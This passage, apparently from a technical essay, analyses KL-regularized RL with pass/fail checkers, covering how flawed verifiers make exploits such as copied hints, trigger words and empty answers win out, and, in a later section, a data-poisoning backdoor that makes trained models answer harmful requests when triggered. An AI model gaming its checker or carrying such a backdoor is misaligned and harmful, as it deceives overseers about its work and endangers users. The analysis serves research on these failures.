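| 0.2 | 0.48% | 96.9% | 12.8% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.50% | 99.5% | 87.3% | 8.7% |
| Limit as β → 0 | 0.50% | 99.5% | 90.9% | 9.1% |

The faulty check does almost no harm on the easier prompt, however small $\beta$ is, but it dominates the result on the harder prompt because there are few correct answers to outweigh it. When $s = c$, the limit is 50%.

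Rejecting correct answers makes this worse, because $c$ includes only the correct answers that pass. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers accept 86 to 93% of correct answers to mathematics questions on average, but only 35 to 58% of correct answers to general-science questions. If a checker rejects half the correct answers to the easier prompt, the limiting share of $S$ doubles to 1%.

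The protection also depends on outputs in $S$ and correct answers getting exactly the same reward. Suppose developers add a bonus of 0.1 for good formatting, and outputs in $S$ earn it while correct answers don't. At $\beta = 0.01$, the bonus multiplies the ratio of $S$ to correct answers by 22,000, which raises the share of $S$ on the easier prompt from 0.5% to 99%.

### Checkers that make random mistakes

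Now suppose the checker passes a correct answer with probability $t$ and an incorrect one with probability $f$, with a fresh random draw each time it scores an answer. Average rewards are then $t$ and $f$, and the objective depends only on averages. So

$$\text{odds of a correct answer} = \frac{c}{1-c}\;e^{(t-f)/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.001$, a difference of 0.01 between $t$ and $f$ changes the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 22,000. If the reference model is right 20% of the time, the ideal policy is right 99.98% of the time when $t$ is larger and about 0.001% of the time when $f$ is larger. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same difference in favor of $t$ would raise accuracy only from 20% to 21.6%.

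A difference this small would be hard to detect during training. When pass rates are near one half, reducing the standard error of the measured difference to 0.01 takes about 5,000 scored answers of each kind.

The formula also fails for checkers that give the same answer the same verdict every time, as most unit tests and string-matching rules do. Let $t$ and $f$ now be the fractions of the reference model's correct and incorrect answers that pass. The odds multiplier becomes

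$$\frac{t\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - t}{f\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - f},$$

which never exceeds $t/f$ when $t$ is larger than $f$. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, Cai and colleagues measured a language-model verifier on the MATH-500 benchmark that wrongly accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Starting from 20% accuracy at $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum would be 97% accurate if those mistakes were redrawn each time, but only 38% accurate if they were fixed.

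A neural network probably falls somewhere between the two. If the wrongly passed answers share a recognizable feature, such as an opening phrase, the network can learn to produce them selectively. If they have nothing in common, it can't easily separate them from other wrong answers, and the average pass rate is what matters. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the experiments they survey that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate.

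Lv and co-authors, cited in the survey, reversed the rewards for 40% of training questions. Applied to each prompt separately, the formula predicts that the model will learn to answer those questions wrongly. But Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained on correct rewards. The model's shared weights seem to have averaged the rewards across all the questions, for which $t - f$ was 0.2. Llama-3.1-8B was less tolerant and collapsed when only 30% of questions had reversed rewards.

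One correction that Cai and colleagues propose replaces each reward with an unbiased estimate of the true reward, which is $(\tilde r - f)/(t-f)$ for a checker with known error rates. Subtracting $f$ doesn't change the optimum, and dividing by $t-f$ has the same effect on it as multiplying $\beta$ by $t-f$. The correction therefore restores the clean optimum when mistakes are random. It doesn't help with a fixed set $S$, because it changes the rewards of $S$ and of correct answers by the same amount.

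### No penalty at all

At $\beta = 0$ the objective is the pass rate, and every distribution over passing outputs maximizes it. A policy that produces only correct answers and one that produces only outputs in $S$ both score 1, so the result about prior ratios no longer follows from the objective.

With a positive coefficient, by contrast, the optimum is unique and gives positive probability to every output that the reference policy can produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that the policy can't collapse. In practice, a very small coefficient does little to prevent collapse. On the easier prompt above, a policy that produces only outputs in $S$ is always wrong, but at $\beta = 0.001$ its objective value is only 0.0053 below the optimum.

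What the policy learns then depends on the path of training. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive that path for exact gradient ascent on average reward, with one adjustable number per output. For outputs $i$ and $j$ with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$,

$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\,a_i - p_j\,a_j,$$

where $\tau$ is training time and $a_i$ is the reward of $i$ minus the policy's current average. If both outputs pass, $a_i$ and $a_j$ are equal and positive, so the more probable output pulls further ahead.

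Suppose a model starts with one correct answer at 20%, one wrongly passed answer at 10% and one failing answer at 70%. The wrongly passed answer starts with a third of the passing probability. I solved the equations without a KL penalty and found that this share falls to 6.6% when 99% of outputs pass, and to 2.3% when 99.9% do. With a KL penalty, the optimum would keep it at a third. If the correct answer starts at 10% and the wrongly passed one at 20%, the correct answer's share shrinks instead.

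Sinha and colleagues describe this divergence as exponential, but with pass/fail rewards the ratio grows only as a power of training time, because $a$ shrinks towards zero as the pass rate approaches 1. They also say the equation holds regardless of KL regularization, but a KL penalty adds a term that pulls the ratio back towards its reference value.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) finds the same winner-take-all behaviour in a model of GRPO. It groups outputs by the method used to solve the problem and shows that the correct method with the highest starting probability eventually wins. The same mathematics applies if we group outputs by whether they pass, which gives an advantage to an exploit concentrated in a single method. Suppose the reference model has ten correct methods with a probability of 2% each and one exploit with 3%. The KL-regularized optimum gives the exploit at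 most 13%, but in the winner-take-all model the exploit's probability approaches 100%.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) tested the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 on a task that required replacing a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% failing answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts passed, but only 2.2% were correct.

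If the model began with the same 1:1 ratio as its fine-tuning data, the KL-regularized optimum would be correct about half the time. Starting probabilities alone can't explain why copying hints became more common than answering correctly. Moya and colleagues attribute such shifts to shared parameters, since an update that makes passing answers more likely relative to failing ones may also make exploits more likely relative to correct answers. Copying a hint is the same simple operation on every prompt, so it probably generalizes faster than applying the rules.

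The researchers also prove that the problem can't be detected from the training record, because its prompts, answers and verdicts would be identical if every passing answer were correct. But outside information helps. When they checked a random quarter of the passing answers and used the results to correct the updates, accuracy rose to 95.2%.

### Learning or collapse in "Rate or Fate?"

Rad and colleagues mainly study random mistakes without a KL penalty. If $u$ is the probability of an incorrect answer, their simplest equation is

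$$\frac{du}{d\tau} = -\eta\,\frac{t-f}{\sigma(u)}\,u^2(1-u)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(u)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, by which GRPO divides. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of $t-f$ determines the direction. If it is positive, incorrect answers disappear; if it is negative, they take over. The size of the difference affects only the speed, hence the paper's phrase "rate, not fate".

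Qwen2.5-3B was trained on about 10,000 Python problems with $\beta = 0$, using pass/fail results from a test suite that were randomly flipped. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| Correct programs passed, t | Incorrect programs passed, f | t − f | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
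| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of the change matches the theory in every row. The claim that noise leaves the final result unchanged remains untested, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisier runs were still behind.

The equation fits the last row less well. A difference of $-0.1$, which means the checker is slightly worse than chance, should move the policy more slowly than a difference of 0.3, but it shifted the log-odds of solving a problem about 17 times as far. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer answers, which the training software cut off and scored as zero, lowering the effective $t-f$ further.

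Adding a KL penalty replaces the sharp boundary at $t = f$ with a stable intermediate point, which lies below the reference model's rate of incorrect answers if $t > f$ and above it if $t < f$. The tilting formula gives shifts in the same directions but of different sizes, because the paper's KL term has a different form from the one used here. The paper's main version, labeled forward KL, pulls on $u$ with a strength proportional to $u(1-u)$, while the reward term contains the square of that factor. In the objective used here, both terms contain the same power of $u(1-u)$, which cancels at the stable point.

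The paper's stable point and the tilted policy differ most at small $\beta$. With a misleading checker, the probability of correct answers shrinks roughly in proportion to $\beta$ at the stable point, but exponentially in $1/\beta$ under tilting. The stable point also depends on the learning rate, which does not affect the optimum of an objective. I would trust the paper more on which way training moves than on how much protection a small penalty gives.

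Under tilting, random mistakes barely lower the best achievable accuracy when $\beta$ is much smaller than $t-f$. For a model that starts at 5% accuracy, flipping 30% of verdicts lowers the optimum from 99.9% to 74% at $\beta = 0.1$, but the loss is negligible at $\beta = 0.01$. In experiments by El Mansouri and co-authors, cited by Gupta and Joshi, models trained with a KL penalty and random flips lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Restoring a standard limit on the size of updates recovered about 6 points in a short test, so at least part of the loss came from the training procedure rather than the objective.

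### Mistakes that a model can learn to exploit

Egashira and co-authors built checkers for arithmetic tasks that wrongly passed any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When it was "Certainly" at the start of the answer, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit the trigger word when it worked only half the time.

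The tilting formula accounts for the half-working trigger. Its average reward is 0.5, compared with 1 for a correct answer, so at small $\beta$ the optimal policy strongly favors correct answers. The formula explains the "python" result poorly. A KL-regularized optimum with 0.6% accuracy would require wrong answers containing "python" to start out about 165 times as common as correct answers on a typical prompt. More likely, training moved the ratio far from its initial value. According to Gupta and Joshi, the drop in accuracy depended on the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by its reward advantage, as we'd expect if the outcome was determined by the training path.

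Li and co-authors provide more direct evidence. They trained a model on mathematics problems against a language-model judge, using ten random seeds. With the same judge, five runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted, and five did not. The optimum depends only on the reward, $\beta$ and the reference model, so it can't explain why the runs differed.

### A backdoor behind a working checker

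Guo and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit pass/fail rewards without changing the checker. They added 200 poisoned prompts, about 2% of the data on average, to ordinary mathematics, science and coding tasks. Each poisoned prompt combined a checkable question with a harmful request, so that a refusal would earn no reward. The checker graded the answers to the checkable questions correctly but ignored the harmful content.

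The researchers trained five models with GRPO and tested them on harmful requests with the trigger. The table shows results for mathematics training.

| Model | Before training | Trained on clean data | Trained on mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% |
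| Llama3-8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% |

Safety scores without the trigger were within about one point of those for clean training. The abstract reports an average effect of 73%, but the published success rates across all three tasks average 14% before poisoned training and 69% after, a rise of 55 percentage points. A request counted as a success if any of eight sampled answers was harmful, so the success rate for a single answer is lower.

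The published loss has no KL term and the listed settings include no KL coefficient, so we can't tell from this experiment what a KL penalty would have prevented. With the number of poisoned prompts held constant, the backdoor was about equally strong in larger and smaller datasets. This fits the earlier analysis of triggers, in which the share of poisoned prompts doesn't affect the optimum.

### KL coefficients in practice

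The table lists KL coefficients from research published in 2025 and 2026. The last column shows how much a reward difference of 1 changes the ratio of two outputs' probabilities at the optimum.

| Training run | β | Reward scale | Factor for a difference of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Li and colleagues, GRPO | 1 | Reward-model scores raised to a high power | 2.7 |
| Sanderson and colleagues, PPO | 0.3 | Reward-model scores | 28 |
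| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO | 0.1 | Log-odds of preference | 22,000 |
| Chen and colleagues, DPO | 0.05 | Log-odds of preference | 485 million |
| *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, image editing | 0.02 | Pass/fail | 5 × 10²¹ |
| *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, image generation | 0.01 | Pass/fail | 3 × 10⁴³ |
| Rad and colleagues, GRPO | 0 | Pass/fail | No limit |

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) trains image models with a judge that applies written criteria and returns pass or fail. It uses the larger KL coefficient for editing because the model has fewer options in that task and collapses more easily. The factors in its two table rows assume that the rewards for a pass and a fail differ by 1. The coefficient of 0.001 that GX-Chen and colleagues call common is even smaller.

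These coefficients aren't directly comparable. A reward difference of 1 is only a moderate preference in DPO, but for a checker it is the full difference between a fail and a pass. GRPO also rescales rewards during training. With an accurate checker, dividing by the standard deviation turns the difference between a pass and a fail into 2 when half the answers pass, and into about 10 when 1% pass. A coefficient of 0.01 is then equivalent to 0.005 or 0.001 on the original scale. The rescaling leaves $S$ tied with correct answers because it treats all passing answers alike.

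In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue that a fixed penalty can't keep a model from concentrating on one way of solving problems. They assign each strategy an overall reward and prove that the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy once the reward gap between the best two is large enough relative to $\beta$.

That follows from tilting if the policy can only make a whole strategy more or less likely. Suppose two equally common strategies pass 90% and 89% of the time. Tilting by these averages at $\beta = 0.001$ makes the first about 22,000 times as likely as the second. If the policy can also favour the passing answers within each strategy, the ratio at the optimum is only 90 to 89.

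In the experiments, GRPO runs with a KL penalty eventually lost accuracy abruptly, as runs without one did. With an accurate checker, the KL-regularized optimum is never less accurate than the reference model on the prompts used in training. So if the checks were accurate, a collapse on those prompts means training moved the policy away from the optimum.
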